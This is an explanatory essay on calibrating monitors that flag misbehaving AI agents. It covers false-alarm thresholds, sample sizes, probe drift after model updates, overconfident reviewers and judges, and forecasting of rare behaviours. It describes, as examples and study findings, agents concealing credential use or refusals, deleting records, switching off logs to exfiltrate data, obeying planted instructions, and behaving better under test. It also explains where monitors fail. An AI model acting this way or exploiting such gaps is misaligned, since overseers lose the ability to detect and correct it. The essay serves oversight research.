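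Some monitors can't meet a limit on false alarms because too many sessions share the top score. Pramod and colleagues tried one monitor that gave about a quarter of harmless records the maximum score. Any threshold that flagged anything would have flagged that quarter, so the monitor had no usable threshold under a 10% limit. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of monitors that warn when an agent is about to fail, found the same problem under the same limit. In 25 of its 48 test runs, the monitor never raised an alert because too many successful agents had also reached the highest risk level.

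The budget also has to cover all the company's monitors together. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors with a 10% limit each produced a combined review rate of 47%. Independent false alarms would have produced a rate of 52%, so the detectors overlapped only a little. The researchers set a single limit on the combined score instead.

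### Do the probabilities mean what they say?

A company that uses the cost rule needs to know whether sessions rated 3% turn out badly 3% of the time, which it can check with a *calibration curve*. The company groups past sessions by the probability the monitor gave them, then plots the observed share of true cases in each group against that probability. If the monitor is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. In this invented example, the points would lie well below it.

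| Stated probability | Sessions | True cases | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 20% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 60% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The monitor ranks the groups correctly, with an AUC of about 0.83. But its Brier score (the average squared error) is 0.0392, which is worse than the 0.0366 from predicting the 3.8% base rate for every session.

The company can fix this without changing the monitor. If it treats the monitor's 5% as 1%, 20% as 10% and 60% as 30%, the Brier score falls to 0.0319. The AUC stays the same, but the number of referrals may change a lot. If the cost rule gives a threshold of 15%, the company would refer 200 sessions using the original probabilities and only 50 using the corrected ones.

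Very small probabilities are much harder to check. If the monitor gives each of 1,000 sessions a probability of 0.1%, the company should expect one true case among them, and finding none or two would give almost no evidence about whether the 0.1% figure was right. For rare escalations, a company may therefore have to rely on a limit on false alarms, which it can check using only harmless sessions.

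### What counts as one alarm

A limit of 5% on false alarms could mean 5% of steps, sessions or tasks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that the limit should apply to whatever takes up a reviewer's time or interrupts the work. Researchers usually test a probe on individual rows of data, such as single steps, but a reviewer who gets an alarm about a coding agent normally has to read the whole session.

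If each harmless step has a probability *p* of setting off an alarm and the steps are independent, a session of *n* harmless steps has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

of setting off at least one. At 5% per step, the false positive rate is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20. To keep it at 5% for a ten-step session, the company would have to allow only about 0.5% per step. For an agent that takes 500 steps, the figure is about 0.01%.

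Steps in one session usually aren't independent, so the company can't work out the false alarm rate per session from the rate per step alone. If the rate per step is 5%, the rate for a ten-step session can range from 5%, when the same harmless sessions set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, when each false alarm falls in a different session. Gao therefore takes the highest score in each session or task and sets the threshold on those scores.

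A monitor can look much weaker when its threshold is set per episode instead of per call. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that detects when an agent is about to leak information. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught most of the leaking calls. But flags clustered within episodes, so the researchers also set a stricter per-episode threshold for a system that halts the agent. At that threshold, the probe caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

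### How many harmless cases does a limit need?

A company can set the threshold at the highest score in a sample of *m* harmless sessions and flag only sessions that score higher. The threshold will be too low if the sample happens to contain no high-scoring harmless sessions.

To see how likely this is, take the score that exactly 5% of all harmless sessions exceed. The company's threshold can let through more than 5% false alarms only if all *m* sessions in the sample fall below that score. If the sessions are independent, the probability of this is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times. To be 95% confident in the threshold, the company needs

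0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 sessions. With 58, even the strictest threshold based on a score in the sample would leave slightly more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. For a limit *α*, the same argument gives *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*).

| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
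| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To cut the 9,999 false alarms in a million sessions to about 100, the company would need a false-alarm limit of 0.01%, which requires nearly 30,000 independent sessions known to be harmless. If the sample included even one session with unnoticed misconduct and a very high score, that score would become the threshold, and the monitor would miss every true case that scored lower.

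With more sessions than the minimum, the company can set a lower threshold and catch more misbehaviour. In one test, Gao had 100 harmless cases and could set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% limit on false alarms. Choosing a threshold that 5% of the sample exceeded would have made it lower, but with less than 95% confidence that the limit would hold for new cases.

Other researchers use similar guarantees. *E-valuator* (2025) checks whether there are enough calibration cases to set a threshold. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer by keeping a running total of suspicion and sounding an alarm when it gets too high. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm went off in 2.4% of successful runs and caught 28% of failures. With a 20% limit, the figures were 16% and 61%. A stricter limit therefore reduces false alarms but misses more failures.

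### Good rankings, poor alarms

Gao applied these rules to four datasets. The table gives results for monitors that combine a probe with a classifier that uses information visible outside the model. In the last three columns, "limit" means the intended maximum false positive rate.

| Data and what the monitor predicts | Harmless cases for calibration | AUC | True cases caught, 5% limit | True cases caught, 10% limit | Actual false positive rate, 10% limit |
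|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| LASR: whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo: whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench: whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

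Gao decided beforehand that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% of true cases at both limits, and none did. The first two monitors came fairly close. On ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 harmless cases were too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms at all, which is why it had no false ones.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch true cases at the chosen threshold. A different probe was tested on AgentDojo, in a task where an agent reads data containing a planted instruction and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry it out. The probe averaged the model's internal activity over the whole request and had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 true cases.

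This can happen because the AUC covers every threshold, whereas an alarm uses only one. Suppose every true case scores higher than 92% of harmless cases but lower than the other 8%. The AUC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of harmless cases misses every true case. The two figures for Gao's probe also used different units, since the AUC treated each attempt at a task separately, while the threshold applied to the highest score among ten attempts at the same task.

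The result is only weak evidence against probes in general. Gao had chosen this one in advance as a secondary monitor, and the test included 38 true cases, two fewer than the 40 Gao had required. A probe that catches 9% of true cases in the long run could plausibly catch none of 38. But even 9% would be poor for a monitor with an AUC of 0.92.

The choice of unit made a large difference on AgentDojo. When Gao treated a single attempt as the unit, the classifier without a probe caught five of 14 true cases at the 5% limit. With ten attempts per task, it caught two of 38. These samples are small, but a company whose agents retry failed tasks should not use a threshold set in a test that allowed only one attempt.

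Choosing a monitor by its AUC can favour the worse alarm. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to rank well at low false positive rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false positive limit it caught 81% of true cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. However, a version designed for the 5% limit did much worse than the original.

A threshold can also fail when the tasks change but the agent and monitor stay the same, as happened on AgentDojo. Gao had calibrated the probe-only monitor to keep its false positive rate below 10%, but it wrongly flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%.

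### When the base rate changes

Sometimes the harmless and serious cases look the same as before but the mix changes. The company can then correct its probabilities with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a score means a 40% risk in a population with a base rate of 31%, and the company wants to use it where the base rate is 1%.

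- The old odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.667.
- The old base-rate odds are 0.31/0.69, or 0.449.
- The new base-rate odds are 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101.
- The new odds are 0.667 × 0.0101/0.449, or 0.0150, which is a probability of about 1.5%.

The score still raises a case's odds by about half, as it did before. It just starts from a much lower base.

The VRAG needs a correction of this kind, because its original sample had a base rate of 31%, compared with 13% to 21% in recent figures from Austria and Germany. A score that meant a 40% risk in the original sample would mean a risk of about 18% at a base rate of 13%, and about 28% at a base rate of 21%. The Austrian and German rates aren't fully comparable, since the Austrian figure covers four years and the German one six. More people reoffend the longer they are followed, so the base rate used in the correction should cover the same period as the prediction.

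AI monitors often need a much larger correction because developers train them on artificial mixtures of examples. If half the training examples are true cases but only one in 10,000 sessions is in actual use, a probe's 90% probability should be corrected to about 0.09%. The company also has to know the base rate in actual use, which is difficult for rare events. If it believes the rate is 1% when it is 0.1%, its corrected probabilities will be about ten times too high.

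The correction assumes that each score is still as common among true cases as it was before, and still as common among harmless ones. Suppose the company tells its coding agents to keep their reports under 50 words. Many harmless agents will now leave out refusals to save space, so an omission is weaker evidence of concealment, and the corrected probabilities will be too high. If the company instead trains its agents to report every refusal, an omission becomes stronger evidence of concealment.

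A threshold set to limit false alarms doesn't need this correction. As Pramod and colleagues point out, a company sets it from the scores of harmless cases, so the false positive rate stays the same however common misuse is. But the threshold stops working if harmless sessions change, as they did in Gao's test with new tasks.

### Thousands of sessions from one model

A company can easily collect 2,995 harmless sessions, but making sure they are independent is much harder. The 400 people in a forensic study have lived different lives, while 400 sessions of one model all share the same weights, and many share the same instructions, tools and type of task. A habit of the model that causes a false alarm in one session may therefore cause false alarms in hundreds.

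In the ST-WebAgentBench test, 173 valid runs produced 2,237 steps for the monitor to score. But many runs were variations on the same tasks, and Gao counted only 28 independent harmless cases. Someone who treated every step as a separate case would have been far too confident.

Statisticians have a rough formula for this loss. If a sample has *n* sessions with *k* sessions from each task, and *r* is the correlation between the scores of sessions from the same task, the sample is worth about

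*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent sessions. Suppose the company runs 60 tasks 50 times each, for a total of 3,000 sessions, and *r* is 0.5. The sample is worth about 118 independent sessions. That is enough for a 5% limit but nowhere near enough for 0.1%. The formula was designed for averages rather than extreme scores, so it is only a guide, but it shows that 60 more tasks would help far more than 3,000 more runs of the same ones.

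A limit on the average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups of tasks. On AgentDojo, the classifier without a probe wrongly flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases at the 5% limit, but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. A company could meet its overall limit while one team got so many false alarms that it stopped reading them. It could set a separate threshold for each team, but each threshold would need its own sample of at least 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit.

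Repeated runs can measure very precisely how a particular model behaves on a particular job. But when a company wants to know whether a threshold will work for future models, each model is arguably one case, however many sessions it runs. By the same arithmetic as before, the company would need to see the threshold work on 59 independent models to be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than 5% of new ones. No developer has that many independent models, especially as each release usually builds on the last.

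### A new release may be a new population

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how well probes work after a model changes. Duan trained probes on two small open models to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. The models then went through 12 kinds of update while the probes stayed the same. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update.

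After *quantisation*, an update that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 1% to 3% of cases. *Fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on new examples, caused a drop of that size in 43% to 54% of cases and left the AUC below 0.70 in about one case in seven. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for requests that should be refused were the least.

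Updates often did more damage at a strict threshold than the loss of AUC suggested. For the probes that recognised high-stakes situations, the median loss of AUC across all updates was only 0.014. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of true cases they caught fell by a median of about 12 percentage points. A company that checked only the AUC after an update might conclude that almost nothing had changed.

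The information a probe needs usually survives the update. When Duan retrained a sample of probes on the updated models, they typically regained 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels, which involved running the same texts through the old and new models and calculating how to convert the new internal activity back into the old form. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, so the company would still have to check its threshold afterwards.

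Duan tested modest updates to models much smaller than today's best, and a major release may change far more. A probe may not fit a new model with a different internal structure. A model judge avoids this problem because it reads text, but its scores can still shift when the agents start writing differently or the judge's developer updates it.

The VRAG's base rate became outdated over decades, but an AI company may have to recalibrate several times a year. Before a release, it can run the new model on a wide range of harmless tasks and set the threshold from the resulting scores. It can't calibrate probabilities of escalation until it has seen outcomes. Each new threshold also has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its limit even if the company does everything correctly, which could mean about one such threshold in 20 releases.

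After the release, the share of sessions flagged may jump, say from 1% to 3%. The probe could have drifted, or the agents could be behaving differently. To find out which, the company can run a fixed set of old harmless transcripts through the new model and score them with the probe. If 3% of these now exceed the threshold too, the probe has probably drifted and needs repair. If the figure is still 1%, the change is more likely to be in the agents or their tasks, and reviewers should read the new flags before anyone raises the threshold.

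## How overconfident are human and model reviewers?

An engineer who reads the coding agent's log can be overconfident in several ways. She may be too sure of a verdict, feeling 95% certain that the agent deliberately hid its use of the credential when only 70% of her verdicts of this kind turn out to be right. She may overestimate a rare risk, putting the chance of a serious incident at 30% when incidents have followed 3% of such sessions. Or she may be falsely precise, reporting a risk of 3.2% when the company's records can't distinguish 2% from 5%.

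Correcting a reviewer's overconfidence can make her overestimate rare misconduct even more. Suppose misconduct occurs in one in 10,000 sessions, and a reviewer is 99% sure that a session is harmless. Her 1% estimate of the chance of misconduct is already far too high. If a colleague persuades her to lower her confidence to 90%, that estimate rises to 10%.

### What more case material does

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp ran the classic experiment on overconfident judgement. He had 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, read a young man's life story in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 five-option questions about him and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Between the first and fourth instalments, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. By the end,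 more than 90% of them were overconfident.

Guessing would have given 20%, so the life story hardly helped with the questions at any stage, although each instalment made the young man more familiar. Reading more of a log can help more. If step 340 shows the agent deleting a record of what it did, a reviewer who reads that far will judge the session better than one who stops at step 50. Oskamp's result therefore seems more relevant to predicting what an agent will do next month than to detecting what it has already done. Reading 500 steps of detail may make a reviewer's prediction more convincing without making it more accurate.

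Extra material can affect language models in a similar way. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models became more confident when evidence came from a more reliable source, but their answers weren't always more accurate. Longer records can also reduce accuracy. *StepShield* (2026) measured how often a model judge caught a rogue agent in time to intervene. The judge scored 0.71 on records of three to eight steps and 0.47 on records of 15 to 20. It did slightly better with the five preceding steps (0.59) than with the whole history (0.55). In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger also found that frontier models miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. A judge becomes more overconfident if its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same, but the results from these two papers cover only accuracy.

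The best evidence that overconfidence doesn't simply grow with the amount of material comes from agents rating their own work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models do long web research tasks and state their confidence after every step. Halfway through, confidence barely separated runs that would succeed from those that would fail, with an average AUC of at most 0.60. At the last step, the AUC was 0.85. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

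The agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their early confidence was about a line they later dropped. By the end they had usually settled on an answer and could assess it. A reviewer who has read a finished log to judge what happened is in a similar position. But a reviewer trying to predict an escalation is still like an agent partway through its search, however much she has read, because the outcome she is judging hasn't happened yet.

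A company could test for Oskamp's effect by stopping reviewers after 50, 200 and 500 steps of logs with known outcomes, and asking each time for a verdict and a probability. If the probabilities become more extreme but the verdicts don't improve, reviewers should read less, or give their probability before they read the rest.

### Can people learn to be less sure?

Overconfidence also affects whether people use a score. In three experiments by Sieck and Arkes, participants used five cues to decide whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They were highly overconfident and performed worse than the equation.

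Telling participants which answers had been right didn't reduce their overconfidence, and neither did ordinary feedback on their calibration. More intensive calibration feedback did reduce it, and also made them rely more on the equation. This suggests that an AI company should do more than circulate the outcomes of old cases. It could regularly show each reviewer how often she was right when she said she was 90% sure. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* also says that a lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence, whereas some kinds of experience raise confidence without improving accuracy.

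In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people were far less overconfident than models of similar accuracy. The people answered 66% of the questions correctly, about as many as GPT-4o, and put their odds of being right at 50:50 for nearly 35% of their answers. Those models are now old, and by July 2026 *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had found two models with lower (better) Brier scores than its human tester. This is a weak comparison of overconfidence, because the Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, so an overconfident model can still score better than a person who knows less. The benchmark also found that newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

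### Measuring a judge's confidence

Researchers usually reduce a calibration curve to one number, the *expected calibration error*. It is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct verdicts, weighted by the size of each group:

error = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) |share correctᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of verdicts in group *i* and *N* is the total. A judge that is 90% confident in every verdict and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points.

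Tests have found large errors in how confident model judges are. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. When the models stated their own confidence, the error ranged from 11.8 points for Qwen3-235B to 74.2 for Mistral-Nemo. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, although a coin flip should be right half the time. The scoring rule was presumably stricter than a single choice between two answers, which would make the larger errors hard to compare with those from other tests.

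Newer judges do better on an easier kind of task, but they are still overconfident. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) asked ten models whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and gave them a rubric for expressing confidence from 0 to 100. With the rubric alone, the models' errors ranged from 8 to almost 18 points. Hsiao then added a warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident, and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. The table gives the error in points for five models.

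| Judge | Rubric only | Rubric, warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the warning. Arguing both sides on its own barely changed the error. Most of the error remained in the newest model from each developer, so the warning may become less useful with later releases.

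The warning is also crude, because every judge gets the same one whether or not it is true of that judge. In monitoring, this could do harm. A judge that lowers its confidence in "harmless" from 99% to 90% makes the same mistake as the modest reviewer, and the company may then have hundreds of thousands of ordinary sessions each rated 10% likely to involve misconduct.

### Repeated sampling and other sources of confidence

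A company can estimate a judge's confidence by running it several times and counting how often it reaches the same verdict. Tian and colleagues ran each judge ten times and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. Compared with asking the judge for a number, this raised GPT-4o's error from 39 to 47 points and GPT-4.1-nano's from 57 to 67, but lowered Mistral-Nemo's from 74 to 69.

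Agreement between runs measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Repeated runs can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. But they can't supply a fact missing from the transcript, and neither can a second model reading the same transcript.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probability it assigned to its verdict word. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and that those that do often give values above 0.999 when the answer has a fixed format. On three Qwen models, the probabilities tended to be higher when the verdict was wrong.

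Qi and colleagues instead have the judge break its evaluation into smaller checks. They measure, among other things, whether the checks support the final verdict, and a fitted formula turns these measurements into a confidence score. On the Qwen models, the score separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.32 to 0.49 for the word probabilities. On GPT-5.4-mini, its AUC was 0.66 to 0.80. This resembles Dawes's approach, in which the judge rates the items and a formula combines them. The results are modest, but they suggest that a company should keep a judge's item ratings as well as its overall verdict.

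Asking the judge to think longer has had mixed results. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before answering made models more confident, especially when they were wrong. *ConfidenceBench* found that more reasoning generally improved calibration in newer models. A company would have to test whether longer reasoning helps its own judge.

Training a judge to rank better can also make its probabilities less accurate. When Quan and colleagues trained a small judge on labelled cases, its average AUC on unseen sources rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but its Brier score worsened from 0.180 to 0.190 and its *log loss* worsened from 0.550 to 1.373. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A wrong answer given with 60% confidence has a log loss of 0.92, and one given with 99.9% confidence has a log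 loss of 6.9. A judge that answered 50% every time would have a log loss of 0.69, about half that of the trained judge.

### When the correction moves to another task

If a judge is consistently overconfident, a company can use past outcomes to correct the judge's probabilities, but the correction may fail on other kinds of task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections for eight small judges on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summaries. They compared Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, with temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number and moves every probability towards or away from 50%.

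| Correction | Made the Brier score worse, fitted on another task | Made it worse, fitted on 16 cases from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% of transfers | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% of transfers | 9% |

The more flexible correction gained much more from the 16 cases, presumably because it had been fitted more closely to the old task. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately, and its uncorrected probabilities were better than those of the small judges. A Platt correction imported from another task made its Brier score worse on average, while one fitted on the new task improved it.

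No method can replace these outcomes with unlabelled records. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example. Suppose a company has a set of identical-looking sessions, and a quarter of them will turn out badly in one possible future and three quarters in another. The records are the same in both futures, so any method must give the same probability in both, and that probability will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

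Improved probabilities can lead to worse decisions if the company doesn't adjust its threshold. In one test, a correction pushed many scores below a fixed 50% threshold. The share of cases the system accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Calibrated on balanced data

These judges all worked on questions where both answers were fairly common. In Tian and colleagues' test, exactly half the answers were right, and Quan and colleagues built their collection with similar numbers of cheating and honest records. A judge perfectly calibrated on such data will greatly overestimate the risk in ordinary traffic unless the company corrects for the base rate.

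The expected calibration error can hide this. Suppose a monitor gives every session a 1% chance of misconduct and the true rate is 0.01%. Its error is 0.99 percentage points, lower than that of any judge in Hsiao's test. But it overestimates the risk a hundredfold, and over a million sessions it predicts 10,000 cases when there are 100. For rare events, the company should add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of cases it finds.

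The usual corrections for overconfidence can make this worse. Temperature scaling reduces confidence by moving probabilities towards 50%, so a typical correction would turn a stated risk of 5% into about 19%. A small set of labelled cases is very unlikely to reveal the problem, because if one session in 10,000 is a true case, 16 randomly chosen sessions have only a 0.16% chance of including one.

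### Can a risk estimate apply to one case?

Forensic psychologists have argued about how precise a risk estimate for one person can be. Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed in 2007 that actuarial tools such as the VRAG and the Static-99 were too imprecise to use on individuals. They calculated a margin of error for a risk group, then calculated one for a single person by putting a sample size of one into a standard formula. The group margins were tolerable, but the individual margins were so wide that the researchers considered the individual estimates practically useless.

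Of 400 earlier sessions with the same risk score as the coding agent, 12 were followed by an incident. Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of about 1.7% to 5.2% for the group. Setting the sample size to one widens the range to 0% to 81%.

Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that the tool's quality can't be judged from the individual range. A person either commits another offence or doesn't, so any range meant to cover the outcome itself will stretch across most of the scale. For example, a fair coin has exactly a 50% chance of landing heads, but the formula with a sample of one gives a range of 5% to 95%. The range is wide because there is only one toss, not because the 50% figure is wrong. In 2015 the statisticians Imrey and Dawid concluded that the original argument was seriously mistaken.

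The critics seem right. The 3% for the agent's session comes from 400 sessions, so the calculation shouldn't use a sample size of one. The calculation draws on Allport's old complaint that a group's rate isn't an individual's chance. Even if each session is certain to end well or certain to end badly, a company that can't tell which are which still has to decide what to do with all of them, and the 3% is useful for that.

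But the objection is partly right, because the group rate is itself uncertain, and sometimes this affects the decision. If the company reads logs whenever the risk is above 1%, it would read them at any rate from 1.7% to 5.2%. If it shuts agents down when the risk is above 3.8%, its records aren't enough to decide whether to shut this one down, and reporting the risk as "3.0%" would hide that.

The estimated risk also depends on which group the session is compared with. Suppose the session also belongs to a group of 50 that touched payment data, and five of those led to an incident. That rate is 10%, with a range of about 4% to 21%. Neither this rate nor the 3% for sessions with the same score is the session's one true risk, and reviewers can't choose between the groups by calculating margins of error. A reviewer should therefore see the counts and the group's definition with the percentage,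 such as "12 of 400 sessions with the same score, about 3%, plausibly 2% to 5%."

### Ten thousand clean sessions

A company can also be overconfident that nothing will go wrong. Suppose it runs 10,000 test sessions before a release and sees no escalation. If each session has an independent chance *p* of an escalation, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

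(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 10,000 sessions the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. This is the highest rate that the test doesn't reject, not a forecast. If the company then runs a million sessions, that rate would mean 300 escalations. The next table shows how easily a model with lower rates would pass.

| True rate | Chance that all 10,000 test sessions are clean | Expected escalations in a million sessions |
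|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,333 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

To bring the upper limit down to one escalation per million sessions, the company would need three million clean tests.

Even the limit of 300 per million assumes that the company would have noticed every escalation. If its monitor catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 500. The limit also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the 10,000 sessions are 200 tasks run 50 times each, and runs of the same task tend to end the same way, they may be equivalent to only about 400 independent sessions. The limit would then be closer to 7,500 per million. None of these limits would hold for real use if the model behaves better in tests.

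### Forecasting from near misses

Some clean sessions come closer to misbehaviour than others, which the rule of 3/*n* doesn't take into account. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. The researchers measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer once may still produce a harmful one in 0.1% of attempts. They calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or estimate it by sampling many answers.

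They then look at how the worst queries get worse as the sample grows. Each elicitation probability *p* becomes a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

For many kinds of data, theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. On the original scale, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

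In an invented example, a company tests 1,000 queries. The worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability *p* of one in a million, and for the worst in 1,000, *p* is one in 10,000. So −log *p* falls by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold, and the company assumes that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
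|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

No test query came close to causing visible trouble, but the company should expect a million queries to include one that triggers the behaviour about once in 15 attempts. To find the chance that anything goes wrong at all, it also has to include the many queries with smaller probabilities:

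1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants and tested whether any would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no test case had raised the probability of the bad answer above 50%, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for a simpler statistical model.

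When deciding whether to release a model, underestimating a risk is more serious than overestimating it. When the researchers forecast the worst query in the misuse tests, their method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, though much narrower than "somewhere between zero and 300".

The forecasts depend on just ten test results, so a different sample of queries can change them considerably. They also assume that queries in deployment will resemble those in the test, but attackers change their methods and customers find new uses for a model. If a model misbehaved only in response to a rare trigger, and the test contained nothing like that trigger, the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. The researchers tested forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. Forecasting from 10,000 sessions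 to a million is well within that range, but nobody has checked forecasts from 10,000 to a billion.

Applying the method to agents would be harder still. The researchers mostly forecast a single answer, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps to switch off the logs and copy data out. The company would have to estimate each session's elicitation probability by restarting it many times. With 20 restarts, a session with a 1% chance of escalating would usually show no escalation, yet the method needs to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Since only the highest values matter, the company could restart every session a few times, drop those with no sign of trouble, and spend most of its computing power on the rest.

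## Does acting on a flag prevent harm?

Structured professional judgement (SPJ) predicts violence about as well as a score does. Its main defence is that it is also supposed to guide prevention. Suppose the psychologist rated the man who attacked his brother as high risk, and recommended supervised medication, alcohol tests and a different address. If the hospital follows her advice and he never attacks anyone again, her assessment has succeeded, but her "high" rating will count as a mistake in a study of predictive accuracy.

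Part of the defence is political. Hart, one of the psychologists behind the HCR-20, warned in 2011 that if professionals claim they can identify dangerous people precisely, policymakers will respond with extreme measures against those people. An AI company could make a similar mistake by shutting down every agent above some score, when withdrawing one credential would have been enough.

If the defence is right, places that adopt SPJ should have less violence than similar places that don't. An AUC can't show this, and hardly any HCR-20 research has tested it. The best evidence comes from courts and youth services, and most of it is about scores.

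### What happened when courts adopted risk tools

Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements* (2019), reviewed 22 studies covering 1,444,499 people. Each study compared people whom staff had assessed using a risk tool with people whom they hadn't. Of the 17 tools, 16 added up a score, and the other was the SAVRY, an SPJ tool for young people.

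The table gives odds ratios, with 95% ranges in brackets. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with a tool. For example, if courts had previously detained half of all defendants, a ratio of 0.63 would mean they now detained about 39%.

| Outcome | All studies | Without studies at serious risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Detention or another restrictive placement | 0.63 (0.48 to 0.82) | 0.70 (0.44 to 1.10) |
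| Any reoffending | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.79 to 1.02) |
| Violent reoffending | 0.70 (0.49 to 1.00) | No studies to remove |
| Violations, such as missing a court date | 1.03 (0.82 to 1.28) | No studies to remove |

The tools seem to have reduced detention without increasing crime. But once the reviewers removed the weakest studies, chance could explain both the fall in detention and the fall in reoffending. Most studies compared the same place before and after it adopted a tool, when American incarceration was falling anyway. Several places introduced other reforms at the same time, such as alternatives to detention.

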